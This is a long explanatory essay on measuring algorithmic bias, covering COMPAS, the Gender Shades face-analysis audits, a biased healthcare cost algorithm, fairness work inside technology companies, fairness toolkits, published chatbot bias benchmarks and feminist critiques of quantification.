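I think the critics came out ahead in this dispute. Before 2016, a court could treat "unbiased" as a property that a vendor had either tested for or not. After that, anyone defending a risk score had to say which errors they would accept and for which people.

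The practical consequences were smaller. According to a hostile commentary reposted by the AI Incident Database, the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited ProPublica's study in a decision limiting the use of risk scores. That decision, *State v. Loomis* (2016), required written warnings about the scores, including one about possible racial disparities. But the court upheld the defendant's sentence, and judges could keep using COMPAS. Neither side's figures addressed whether a court should detain anyone based on a prediction.

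### Gender Shades and the companies it named

*Gender Shades* had a more visible effect on the products it criticised. Buolamwini and Gebru tested software that guesses whether a face is male or female, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a suitable test. In one US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail on most of them and still get an excellent score. The researchers collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels, using a standard six-point scale.

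The three programs misclassified between 21% and 35% of the darker-skinned women, but fewer than 1% of the lighter-skinned men. A company that looked only at their overall accuracy, which was 88% to 94%, might have thought they were ready to sell. The European photographs tended to be sharper, which might have explained the difference in error rates, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the South African politicians alone, whose photographs were of consistent quality, and found the same pattern. In that analysis, Microsoft's program made mistakes only on darker-skinned women.

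As with COMPAS, there had been earlier warnings. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study which found that face recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. A 2015 government report had found that gender classifiers did worse on women's faces. *Gender Shades* differed from these in combining skin type with gender and in how Buolamwini and Gebru dealt with the companies. They sent the results to all three in December 2017, without naming any of them in the paper, and gave them time to respond. In February 2018 the *New York Times* covered the study, and the published version named the companies. Each company and its customers could now see how its rivals had done.

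Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three original companies had released new versions. IBM took 66 days from the first notice, and the other two took about 190. Microsoft and IBM both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates. Overall error rates also fell, by 6 to 8 percentage points.

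The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is suggestive, but weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have been improving just as quickly from a worse starting point. Kairos was also not much worse than IBM. And a company can improve on one set of photographs without improving as much on others. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured, because it counted only cases where its program was at least 99% confident.

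*Gender Shades* also gave campaigners something to cite. It appears in a letter from Amazon's shareholders asking the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and in letters to federal agencies from Kamala Harris, then a senator. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville restricted or banned the technology, with support from a coordinated campaign by the American Civil Liberties Union. In June 2020, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. This was two years after the audit, during mass protests in the United States over the police killing of George Floyd. The error rates are unlikely to have produced those decisions without the protests, but the protests probably would not have affected this product so quickly if it had not already been notorious.

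Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who they are, but recognition had disparities too. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST reported that most of the face recognition algorithms it had studied performed differently across demographic groups. Many of them produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. False matches, in which the software identifies two people as the same person, can lead to wrongful arrests.

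*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that different companies have moved into the lead in NIST's September 2026 results, but these disparities between groups persist. Meanwhile, face recognition has spread. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026), a critical opinion piece, describes how federal immigration agents in Minnesota used a phone app this year to scan the faces of people they encountered and search for them in government databases. The government had already been warned about error rates.

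Inaccuracy is also only part of the problem. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, reports that police in the Florida city treated the software's candidate matches as grounds for arrest, when they should have treated them as leads to investigate. Equal error rates would have spread the wrongful arrests more evenly but would not have led police to check the matches.

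### A harm that patients could not report

In the cases so far, people had some chance of noticing that something was wrong. But when an algorithm leaves a patient out of a care programme, the patient usually does not know the algorithm exists.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the healthcare model mentioned earlier, which used predicted costs to choose patients for extra help such as more nursing time and easier appointments. The researchers had records from a large teaching hospital for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, including the algorithm's scores, the patients' later costs and their illnesses.

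A check of costs alone would have found little wrong, because the score was well calibrated as a forecast of spending. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the score that automatically qualified people for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score because less money was spent on them than on equally ill white patients. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 18% to 47%.

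The researchers took the result to the manufacturer, which confirmed it by repeating the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a new version that predicted health as well as cost. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same scores, and the new version reduced that excess illness by 84%.

This is probably the best case for quantification. No collection of complaints would have revealed the problem, and a doctor who noticed that one sick patient had missed out could not have known that the choice of outcome was to blame. The number also pointed to a remedy. However, the 84% does not measure how much patients gained, because it comes from testing the revised score on existing records.

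### Why a biased algorithm can be easier to catch than a biased person

Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the health study, had also studied discrimination by people. In a famous experiment, he and the economist Marianne Bertrand sent employers fictitious résumés that were identical except for the name. Narayanan recounts that applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than applicants with Black-sounding names. The experiment took a great deal of work, and it showed discrimination across a job market but not why any particular employer had turned anyone down.

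Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein turn this contrast into a general argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). A manager who rejects an applicant can always give a reason, which may be false even if she sincerely believes it. Nobody can rerun her decision with the applicant's race changed, or ask her to judge ten thousand other applicants under the same conditions.

With an algorithm, an investigator can do something close to both. Somebody also had to choose what the algorithm should predict, which information it could use and which past cases it should learn from. Each choice can leave a record, and a court can ask the people responsible to justify it. In the health case, the crucial choice was to predict cost. Once the researchers had identified that choice, they could test an alternative.

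The four argue that discrimination becomes easier to detect only if organisations have to keep the relevant data and let investigators examine it. The cases above support this. ProPublica needed Florida's records law, Buolamwini and Gebru could test programs that any developer could use, and Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's records. A private employer's hiring software may allow none of these kinds of access, and its decisions can then be just as hard to question as a manager's.

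Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) make a broader case in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*. One role they describe for computing is to diagnose a social problem by measuring it and showing how it appears in a technical system. The health study is a good example. Abebe and colleagues say that a diagnosis does not solve the problem, but they think it can be worth having before anybody knows the solution.

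Technical experts can also rebut a system's promoters by showing that it cannot do what they promise. In 2017 the US immigration agency ICE wanted software to predict which visa applicants would contribute to society and which might commit crimes or terrorist acts. More than fifty computer scientists and other experts wrote to the government that no such software could work reliably, and the agency dropped the plan the following year. The experts did not need to measure a disparity to make their case. The agency could discount civil-rights groups that called the plan unjust, but the people who would have had to build the software were harder to ignore. Experts can also use Chouldechova's equation to rebut any vendor who promises a risk score that is fair by every measure.

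Even Narayanan (2025), a critic of the field, agrees in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that bias is easier to quantify in a centralised automated system than in the scattered human decisions it replaces. He thinks this helped scholars and civil rights groups draw new attention to old inequalities.

### What else was there?

These cases don't show that measuring a disparity usually leads to change, because they are famous for the changes that followed. To estimate how often it does, a researcher would have to start with a list of published studies that found disparities, including Whiteacre's study and the 2012 study of police face recognition, and find out what followed each one.

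Narayanan finds it surprisingly hard to name many cases in which treating an algorithmic harm as discrimination led to an adequate remedy. He says that none of the better outcomes would have happened without public scrutiny or, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it. One of his examples is Facebook's system for reducing demographic skew in who sees certain advertisements. Researchers measured such a skew in 2019, when civil rights groups were already suing the company, and Facebook built the system under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The number mattered, partly because the government could write numerical targets into the settlement, but Facebook had to meet those targets because of the lawsuit.

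Another of his examples fits less well. Amazon scrapped an experimental tool for rating job applicants' résumés after finding that it penalised women. According to Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, so its managers seem to have acted before the public knew about the problem. The maker of the health algorithm also began work on a correction before the study appeared, although it knew the study was coming. Press coverage and lawsuits clearly help, but they do not always seem necessary.

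These quieter successes also resemble *Gender Shades* in that the organisation could fix the problem without giving up much. Amazon abandoned an experiment. The health company could change what its score predicted and still sell it to the same customers. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ ended up with more accurate products. Broward County had no such option. Because the two groups had different rearrest rates, a version of COMPAS with equal false positive rates would have failed some other test, and whoever asked for it would have had to say how many more reoffenders they were willing to miss.

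## What happens in companies when ethics has to be shown in numbers?

Buolamwini and Gebru did not work for the companies whose software they tested, so they could publish their figures and wait for a response. An employee who finds a similar problem has to persuade colleagues who are already responsible for other metrics. Many technology companies choose a "North Star" metric, such as monthly users or revenue, and derive targets for each team from it. Teams set quarterly goals to match, and managers judge people partly by how much they contributed. Employees can work on fairness under this system without anyone forbidding it, but they have to do it in whatever time they have left.

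Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars. The ethics workers seldom met open hostility, but product teams tended to say they would love to help and later that they had to get to launch. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, was once told that everything would change if the chief executive agreed to tie a North Star metric to ethics or fairness. Dave said it "would have just changed everything", which suggests that it never happened.

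An earlier study, *Ethics Owners* (Moss and Metcalf, 2020), found the same wish among employees whose job is to turn public pressure into new company practices. One of their difficulties was that the usual metrics could not measure what they achieved. If an ethics owner persuades a team to drop a harmful feature, the harm does not occur, and its absence is hard to show in a quarterly report. Moss told the radio programme Marketplace, in *Tech companies should make it someone's job to think about ethics*, that most interviewees wanted good metrics, both for their own work and for their products' effects on society.

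He also said that such metrics might miss people on whom a company has little data. A ride-hailing company has plenty of data on its passengers but very little on people who rely on public transport, even if its cars are changing their neighbourhood. Moss and Metcalf still recommend developing new measures of social benefit. But in an article by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), Moss argues for an ethics that puts care and dignity above "narrow, quantified framings of risk and liability".

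### Who has to prove what

James, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, was a doctoral student interning at a company that depended on engagement, meaning how much people used its products. His job was to measure the benefits of adding friction, which would make the products more responsible but would probably reduce their use. To justify adding friction, his team had to link the platform to real-world harm convincingly enough that the company would believe it would lose more money by leaving the product alone. James saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and the company's data systems were not much help in looking for it.

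A simple calculation shows how demanding this was. Suppose adding friction would prevent a harm but reduce the company's revenue by C. Without friction, the harm has a probability p of eventually costing the company an amount L. A company interested only in profit should add the friction whenever p × L is greater than C.

The company can estimate the cost of adding friction in a few weeks, by adding it for a random share of users and measuring how much less they use the product. It has no comparable way to estimate the chance of a scandal or how much one would cost, because the harm may be rare, take years to appear, or affect people who do not use the product. Suppose friction would cost $1 million, and the team's best estimate is a 10% chance of a scandal costing $30 million. The expected loss is $3 million, so the company should add friction. But the true chance might be only 2%, which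 would make the expected loss $0.6 million. If managers insist on proof, they will leave the product alone even though their best estimate favours changing it.

The calculation also counts only the company's losses, so harm to people who never sue, leave the platform or talk to a journalist adds nothing to L.

Managers could reasonably ask anyone who proposes extra spending or delay to justify it, since otherwise any employee could hold up a launch on a hunch. But companies seem to accept much weaker evidence for a new product. One consultant told Ali and colleagues that investors put large sums into products because of a speculative reward. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who did ethics work at eight technology companies, and found that many product leaders dismissed the harms of AI as hypothetical. One interviewee said that the arguments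 for ethics work could not compete with a promise to add 20% to the main metric by the end of the third quarter. That promise is also a forecast, but it probably sounds more solid because the company already tracks the metric and can check whether the promise came true.

Product leaders can also treat a lack of evidence of ethical problems as a sign that there are none. A director called Siva told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. Each team had its own launch metrics, and he said ethical issues "rarely surface". But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. If its launch metrics did not compare results by race, they could not have revealed such bias.

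James's case looks more like displacement than the virtual-reality engineer's does, because his company weighed a measure of engagement against a harm that nobody could measure. But a company that cared mostly about revenue might have ignored the harm even without metrics. The interviews are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

Ali and colleagues also found that the people most committed to this work often came from groups that face discrimination. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, felt she had to speak up when something terrible was happening and stay diplomatic when colleagues were hostile. So the people with the most first-hand knowledge of a harm may also risk their careers the most by trying to prove it.

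### "What's the threshold?"

Some ethics workers do have figures, often from fairness toolkits, software that calculates fairness metrics and suggests ways to reduce disparities. One told Ali and colleagues that when he recommended these toolkits, engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" The question was reasonable, since engineers need to know when the job is finished, but he often had no clear answer. The law set no threshold, and the right one depended on what fairness required of the particular product. Several interviewees hoped regulation would settle such questions, though some feared a single rule for every kind of product.

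A threshold can also encourage a team to do the wrong thing. Suppose the lender in the earlier example tells its engineers that group B's false positive rate must be no more than twice group A's. The original rule fails this test, but the engineers can pass it by switching to the stricter rule, which also refuses people with a score of 30%. The system then wrongly refuses 14 more people in group A and 21 more in group B.

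Before a company can set a threshold, it has to choose a metric and the groups to compare. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* reports that 33 practitioners on ten teams at three technology companies had trouble making these choices and finding suitable data. Ahlawat and colleagues describe a social media company that had too little demographic data to compare groups, so its ethics team measured how unequal individual users' experiences were and tried to reduce that inequality. This seemed likely to help disadvantaged groups, but overall inequality can fall while one small group remains just as badly off.

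Another team had hundreds of possible subgroups and discussed summary figures, such as how widely the model's performance varied across them. Engineers can track one figure more easily than several hundred, but they would have to look at the results for each subgroup to find out who was getting the worst service.

### Low scores and compulsory forms

Despite these problems, numbers do get engineers' attention. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, spoke to 23 practitioners from 17 companies. One product manager who had struggled to get other teams to accept anything new began scoring their work from 1 to 10. A model feature without any analysis of fairness or explainability got a low score. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager said. Another product manager found it much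 easier to explain to data scientists why fairness was important after calculating demographic disparity.

These reports describe fairly directly how a number legitimised a concern, but they come from the people who used the numbers, not from the engineers who responded to them. The 1-to-10 score also seems to have rewarded teams for doing an analysis, whatever it found.

The practitioners did not have much faith in their own figures. The second manager thought they were often inaccurate stand-ins for the real harm and lost "a lot of nuances of fairness". A third said that showing engineers something quantitative was a "trick to communicate". An engineer who sees only a score of 7 has no reason to know that the person who produced it thinks of it that way. Similarly, Merry describes how the makers of international indicators understand the indicators' faults better than the officials who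 later rely on them.

The same study describes a success that did not depend on a metric. A data scientist wrote a checklist to help teams consider whether their products might harm users through racial bias, and the company rejected it several times. Then a colleague suggested adding fairness questions to the privacy impact assessment, which every team already had to complete before launching a product, so nobody had to persuade teams to fill it in. People from other teams began to ask whether they could work on fairness too.

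The form worked because a team could not launch without completing it. A compulsory target might work for the same reason. But everyone who described this tactic worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, where privacy reviews were well established. A small company may have no such form to add questions to.

### Measuring a problem without fixing it

Ethics workers told Ahlawat and colleagues that they had far more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem requires little from the product team, while fixing it may delay the launch or remove a feature the team wants to sell. One ethics team got a fairness metric into its company's A/B testing platform, so engineers comparing versions of a product could see the effects on fairness beside the effects on business. But an interviewee warned that getting the metric included was one thing and "having people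 take action on it is another".

An applied scientist had three months to work on a major product before it shipped. The company's message was, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure.

Legal risk was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer calls something a regulatory requirement, that overrides any amount of executive disagreement. A press crisis could also give ethics teams unusual power for a while. Otherwise, many interviewees presented ethics as a matter of product quality. Kate, who had worked in ethics roles at several companies, told Ali and colleagues that she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product.

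That approach works as long as the fairer product is also the more successful one. A manager who worked mainly on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if there was no near-term legal risk and fairness would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done.

Arguments about quality also favour large groups, because companies tend to count the users affected. One engineer wanted to promote better local content about civic life, but the product team objected that such a "little sliver of content" would not advance its main goals. The request for one-handed virtual-reality controls would run into the same problem. A fairness metric has an advantage over an ordinary business metric here because it compares rates. A high error rate is as visible for a small group as for a large one, provided that somebody measures the small group.

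Many of the interviewees saw their job as providing accurate information and did not think they should make the final decision. They thought product managers were better placed to weigh that information against other considerations. On this view, it is not necessarily a failure when a manager doesn't act on a metric, since the manager may have considered it and had a good reason to do something else. But the ethics workers often had little idea how managers reached their decisions, so they could not tell whether this had happened.

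### What 161 studies found

Most of these interviews took place in 2022 or 2023. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who build AI in companies. In the earlier studies, developers often found bias by accident, discussed it informally, or reacted after outsiders reported it. Since 2023, researchers have more often found established procedures for fairness testing, and one study described it as "habitual" for some developers.

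Some companies have also made good documentation a performance indicator for staff. Documentation here means a record of how a team built and tested its system, including what might go wrong. This is perhaps the closest companies have come to Dave's wish, although an employee can meet a documentation target without making the product any fairer.

More than 120 of the 161 papers still report that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in studies from both 2019 and 2025. Practitioners describe short deadlines that leave time only for superficial checks, and many worry about box-ticking. In regulated fields such as finance and recruitment, some organisations formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone with the expertise to do it.

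These findings fit together if testing now takes less work while fixing problems takes about as much as before. Open-source toolkits can calculate a dozen metrics in minutes, but a team may still need three more months to collect better data.

The evidence for progress is somewhat indirect. Much of it compares different people at different companies in different years, so part of the change may reflect whom the researchers reached. In one study, researchers avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this was their impression, not a measure of what their companies did.

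The review's counts have limits too. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The figure of 120 counts papers, so it does not show what share of companies neglect this work. Asking ethics workers about obstacles also makes them likely to report some. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but on either figure, the evidence comes mostly from Western companies.

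### Running every metric in the toolkit

Practitioners can misuse toolkits as well as ignore them. According to Deng and colleagues' review, many practitioners in one study ran every available metric without understanding them, then tried to falsely justify a model with the ones they picked. The original study describes something more innocent than the deliberate deception the review's wording suggests.

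Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, gave 30 practitioners an exercise in which they investigated, for a hospital, whether machine learning could predict which patients would soon be readmitted. Participants explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. Twenty already had experience with one of two popular fairness toolkits. The other ten did the exercise without a toolkit, received a tutorial on one, and then did a similar exercise about how much patients would use medical services.

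Twelve of the 30 ran all the toolkit's fairness metrics without asking what each one meant or whether it suited the problem, and declared the model satisfactory if certain values came out well. Experience seemed to help, as the table shows.

| Experience with algorithmic fairness | Took the toolkit at face value |
|---|---|
| None before the study | 6 of 10 |
| Some | 4 of 9 |
| A lot | 2 of 11 |

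The researchers attributed this to a lack of reflection and did not report any intention to mislead, but the outcome can be much the same as if there had been one. The lender's engineers could honestly report perfect calibration without ever having considered whether calibration was the right test.

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) describes how 11 practitioners worked with toolkits that were new to them. Some dealt with possible sex discrimination by deleting sex from the data. This rarely solves the problem, because other information, such as occupation, can still indicate a person's sex.

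Balayn and colleagues' study also comes closer than the others to testing whether metrics displace other concerns. Before the tutorial, the ten newcomers did not think about fairness metrics on their own. Afterwards, they discussed unfair outputs and how to reduce them. The researchers saw no change in how much participants considered wider harms, such as whether the hospital should be making such predictions at all. The toolkits therefore drew attention to unfair outputs without visibly reducing attention to wider harms.

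But ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and nobody did both exercises without the tutorial, so practice alone might explain some of the improvement. The interviewers' questions may also have mattered. One participant said the conversation had changed their view more than the toolkit had. Participants who had discussed fairness with researchers or colleagues from other disciplines also chose metrics to suit the case, while many who had learned mainly from code looked at all of them.

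### What the published bias scores for chatbots show

An analyst can count the loans a lender's system approves or refuses, but a chatbot writes whole paragraphs, so someone first has to decide what a biased answer looks like. AI companies publish the results of tests for bias in system cards, long reports on a model's abilities and risks. Two Anthropic system cards cover political even-handedness, a benchmark for social stereotypes, and election integrity, both in that order.

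Anthropic released its test of political even-handedness in November 2025. According to AINews, the test consists of 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing sides, such as an essay supporting a policy and an essay attacking it. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers showed equal depth and engagement, whether they acknowledged opposing views, and whether the chatbot had refused to reply.

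eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias* gives these results for four of the models:

| Model (developer) | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 28% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% | 31% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. All of these models have since been replaced by newer ones, but the results still show how much a comparison depends on the choice of score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far ahead of Llama 4 on even-handedness but acknowledged opposing views slightly less often, and a company could advertise either figure. A chatbot can also be perfectly even-handed by writing two equally one-sided essays, which may be what the users asked for.

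The choice of grading model can also affect the result. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. AINews reports high agreement between the graders, but *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that they differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of answers even-handed when one of them was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether that counts as equal treatment depends on what even-handedness means, which a larger sample would not settle.

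Readers may also be suspicious of a company that uses its own model to grade its competitors. Simple favouritism seems unlikely, since Claude scored Gemini and Grok slightly above both Claude models. But Anthropic also chose the topics, the prompts and the definition of neutrality, and a rival that defined neutrality differently might have produced a different ranking. Companies that sell hiring software can have similar influence over their own audits.

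The benchmark for social stereotypes, called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering or BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. In some of them, the text does not contain the answer. It might mention an old man and a young man and then ask which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that there is no way to know. For these questions, the benchmark's standard bias score is:

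Bias score = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ all answers that pick a person) − 1]

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 such questions. It correctly says 980 times that it cannot know, so its accuracy is 98%. In the other 20 cases it picks someone, and 18 of those answers follow the stereotype. The part in square brackets is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, and multiplying by 0.02 gives a bias score of 0.016, or 1.6%. The chatbot seldom guesses, but when it does, it nearly always follows the stereotype. A reader who sees only the score might conclude that it has almost no stereotypes. This could matter in ordinary use, where people may ask it to write a story or rank job applicants and there is no "cannot know" option.

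Readers can use these scores to see whether a model has become better or worse at a particular test, provided the company has not changed the test. The scores are much weaker evidence of how the model treats the people who use it. A chatbot with a low score for stereotyped answers, for example, may still work worse for speakers of some dialects.

The metrics a company publishes may also reflect who is complaining. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic published its political results as the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The timing fits Porter's theory that organizations turn to numbers when they face powerful and suspicious outsiders, though it does not prove that the campaign led to the publication. Less powerful people with other complaints may wait much longer for a score that addresses them.

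### Would a target bring staff and time?

Ethics workers have a practical reason to want a target, even one they think is crude, because companies give people and money to work that has targets, while other work depends on goodwill. One of Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees said that ethics teams' work could be "wiped out overnight", and several of the others lost their jobs shortly before or after the interviews. If a flawed metric gets a team the money to hire engineers, it may protect more people than a subtler account of fairness that brings in no funding.

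Some of the interviews support this. Ahlawat and colleagues found that shared performance indicators helped ethics teams get consistent cooperation from product teams. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, practitioners kept up their documentation partly because it counted towards their performance. Deng and colleagues' 2023 study recommends that companies count time spent on fairness towards performance too, but warns about the contradictions of quantifying something that nobody can observe directly. This would reward the work itself, so nobody would have to agree on a fairness metric.

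Searching for the right target can also take up the time that ethics workers hoped to secure by finding one. Ali and colleagues point out that companies had ethics workers trying to measure results that might not be measurable, when those workers could have been putting useful practices in place. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the study suggests regulation instead, which could give executives a reason to prioritize ethics and protect the workers who raise problems.

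None of these studies tests whether a fairness target brings more staff or time. The teams with shared indicators may have had sympathetic executives who would have supported them anyway. To find out, a company could introduce a fairness target for a randomly chosen half of its product teams. After a year, it could compare how many hours each half had spent on fairness and how many problems each had fixed. It could also check whether the target had displaced other evidence by comparing how many user complaints each half had looked into.

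Technology companies run experiments like this on their products all the time. According to James, his company's managers treated the organisation in much the same way, constantly rearranging teams to see whether the metrics improved. His team had three bosses during his three-month internship.

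## Does reliance on numbers devalue what affected people know?

The ethics workers who wanted a target hoped it would make their colleagues take them seriously. But some critics think that each time a complaint expressed as a number succeeds, the company may learn to expect a number next time. Someone who can offer only her own experience would then find it harder to persuade the company.

Widder applies this worry to AI ethics, drawing on feminist and Black feminist writing about who gets believed. The argument runs roughly like this:

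1. People whom a system harms often know things about it that its makers do not.
2. Institutions more readily believe claims that come in a familiar form, and in technology companies that form is often a number.
3. When campaigners put an ethical concern into numbers, they strengthen the belief that ethical concerns ought to come as numbers.
4. The people who decide what counts as evidence seldom have to reconsider their standards.

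If this is right, then the more authority AI ethics gets from numbers, the less attention affected people will get when they speak from experience. Few people would deny that users notice things engineers miss, or that companies prefer numbers. The argument depends mostly on the claim that using numbers strengthens that preference, and there is little evidence for this.

### Seeing from somewhere

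In *Situated Knowledges*, the feminist theorist Donna Haraway (1988) argues that people always gain knowledge from a particular position, with particular eyes or instruments, but she rejects the view that everybody has their own truth. She calls the pretence of having no position "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". For example, a space probe's picture of Jupiter may look like a plain record of the planet, even though engineers decided which signals to collect and how to turn them into colours. Haraway objects when people hide where their claims come from, because then nobody can be held responsible for those claims, but she does not object to space probes themselves.

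She thinks relativism has the same fault and calls it "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally". If every account is as good as every other, nobody has to answer for theirs. She wants better accounts of a real world and expects them to come from critical discussion between people who see it from different positions.

In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe measured fairness from a judge's point of view and ProPublica measured it from a defendant's. Both figures were useful, and both were situated knowledge in Haraway's sense. On her account, it would be a mistake to present either one as the whole truth about whether the tool was fair. Her theory therefore gives no reason to stop calculating fairness metrics, but it does give a reason to ask whose question each one is meant to answer.

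Haraway sees good reason to trust the view from below, because people without power have often been harmed by someone else's claim to neutrality. But she doesn't think that affected people are always right. She warns against romanticising their view and says it needs critical examination like any other, including what they say about themselves, since "we are not immediately present to ourselves".

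In *The Quantitative/Qualitative Debate and Feminist Research*, Westmarland (2001) describes her survey of taxi drivers in Britain, in which women drivers rarely reported violence. In follow-up interviews, she found that the women had come to treat violent incidents as normal and used the word "violent" only for physical attacks. A researcher who relied on the survey figures would have missed this, as would one who accepted the women's own description without asking further.

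The philosopher Sandra Harding gives marginalised people a more definite role. She belongs to a tradition called standpoint theory, which holds that marginalised groups have a particular claim to knowledge (Doucet and Mauthner, 2005, *Feminist Methodologies and Epistemologies*). Under ordinary objectivity, researchers are expected to keep their values out of their results, but Harding points out that they are unlikely to notice an assumption nearly all of them share. She therefore proposes "strong objectivity", in which researchers examine their own assumptions as critically as their data and start their questions from the lives of people whom the dominant view leaves out.

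The health algorithm shows what strong objectivity might add. Its makers could test how accurately it predicted costs without asking why it was designed to predict costs. Someone who started from the life of a patient with poor access to a doctor would probably have asked that early on. The researchers who exposed the problem did ask, and they used a count of chronic illnesses to answer. Strong objectivity is compatible with quantification and seems to have needed it in this case.

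### Who gets believed

The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term epistemic injustice for wrongs that people suffer as knowers. She describes two main kinds. In testimonial injustice, prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. In hermeneutical injustice, people cannot make proper sense of an experience because their society lacks the concepts for it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment, which women found hard to complain about before it had a name.

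Numbers can help with both. Westmarland cites the sociologist Shulamit Reinharz, who argues that statistics on sexual harassment helped to get it recognised as a problem, and so contributed to the creation of university committees and eventually to legal remedies. A woman who expects disbelief can also point to a figure that does not depend on her reputation, which is why mechanical objectivity appeals to someone whose judgement people already distrust.

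Sara Ahmed, who studied complaints about harassment in universities, is more pessimistic. Widder takes from her the point that an institution may recognise a complaint only if it brings "evidence that took the right form". The complainant has to translate what happened into that form, which reinforces the rules that kept her from being heard. Adjudicators may also think she is too close to the events to be objective, even though that closeness is how she knows about the harassment.

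Kristie Dotson, a Black feminist philosopher, explains why such rules can last. A dominant way of knowing can, in her words, "absorb extraordinarily large disturbances" without changing its structure. The people in charge can dismiss a claim that does not fit as nonsense, without asking whether their standards are at fault. Suppose a user complains that a headset gives her someone else's hands, and an engineer checks the usage logs, finds no error and closes the complaint. He could repeat this check many times without learning from the logs that he should look elsewhere.

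Dotson has also described how people withhold testimony because they expect a hostile response. This makes the critique hard to test, because there is no record of anyone dismissing a complaint that was never made.

### What Widder heard

Widder interviewed 75 technologists between early 2021 and late 2023. Most worked in companies, and 57 were men. One was an engineer whose organisation asked him to fill in model cards. He disliked how subjective the answers were, because somebody else could be given the same card, model and data and "his answer might be different". His team was building software to calculate as much of the card as possible, and he had not worked out whether the questions needed a person to answer them.

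The engineer had a point. If two colleagues disagree because one of them misremembers what was in the training data, software that reads the data will do better than either. But if they disagree about whether a bank should use the model on people with short credit histories, their disagreement may be the most useful thing on the card, and an error rate would not replace it. The engineer's story shows how a team might lose a place to record an affected person's concerns, but he does not describe anyone ignoring such a person.

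The woman who asked for more realistic virtual hands describes being ignored. A famous virtual-reality product already offered different skin colours and one-handed controls, so her request had precedent. When she turned from research papers to her own experience, she worried that colleagues would attribute her opinion to her being a woman of colour, and she did not want to "rock the boat too much". She disliked the grey hands they eventually chose and called the result "colorblind".

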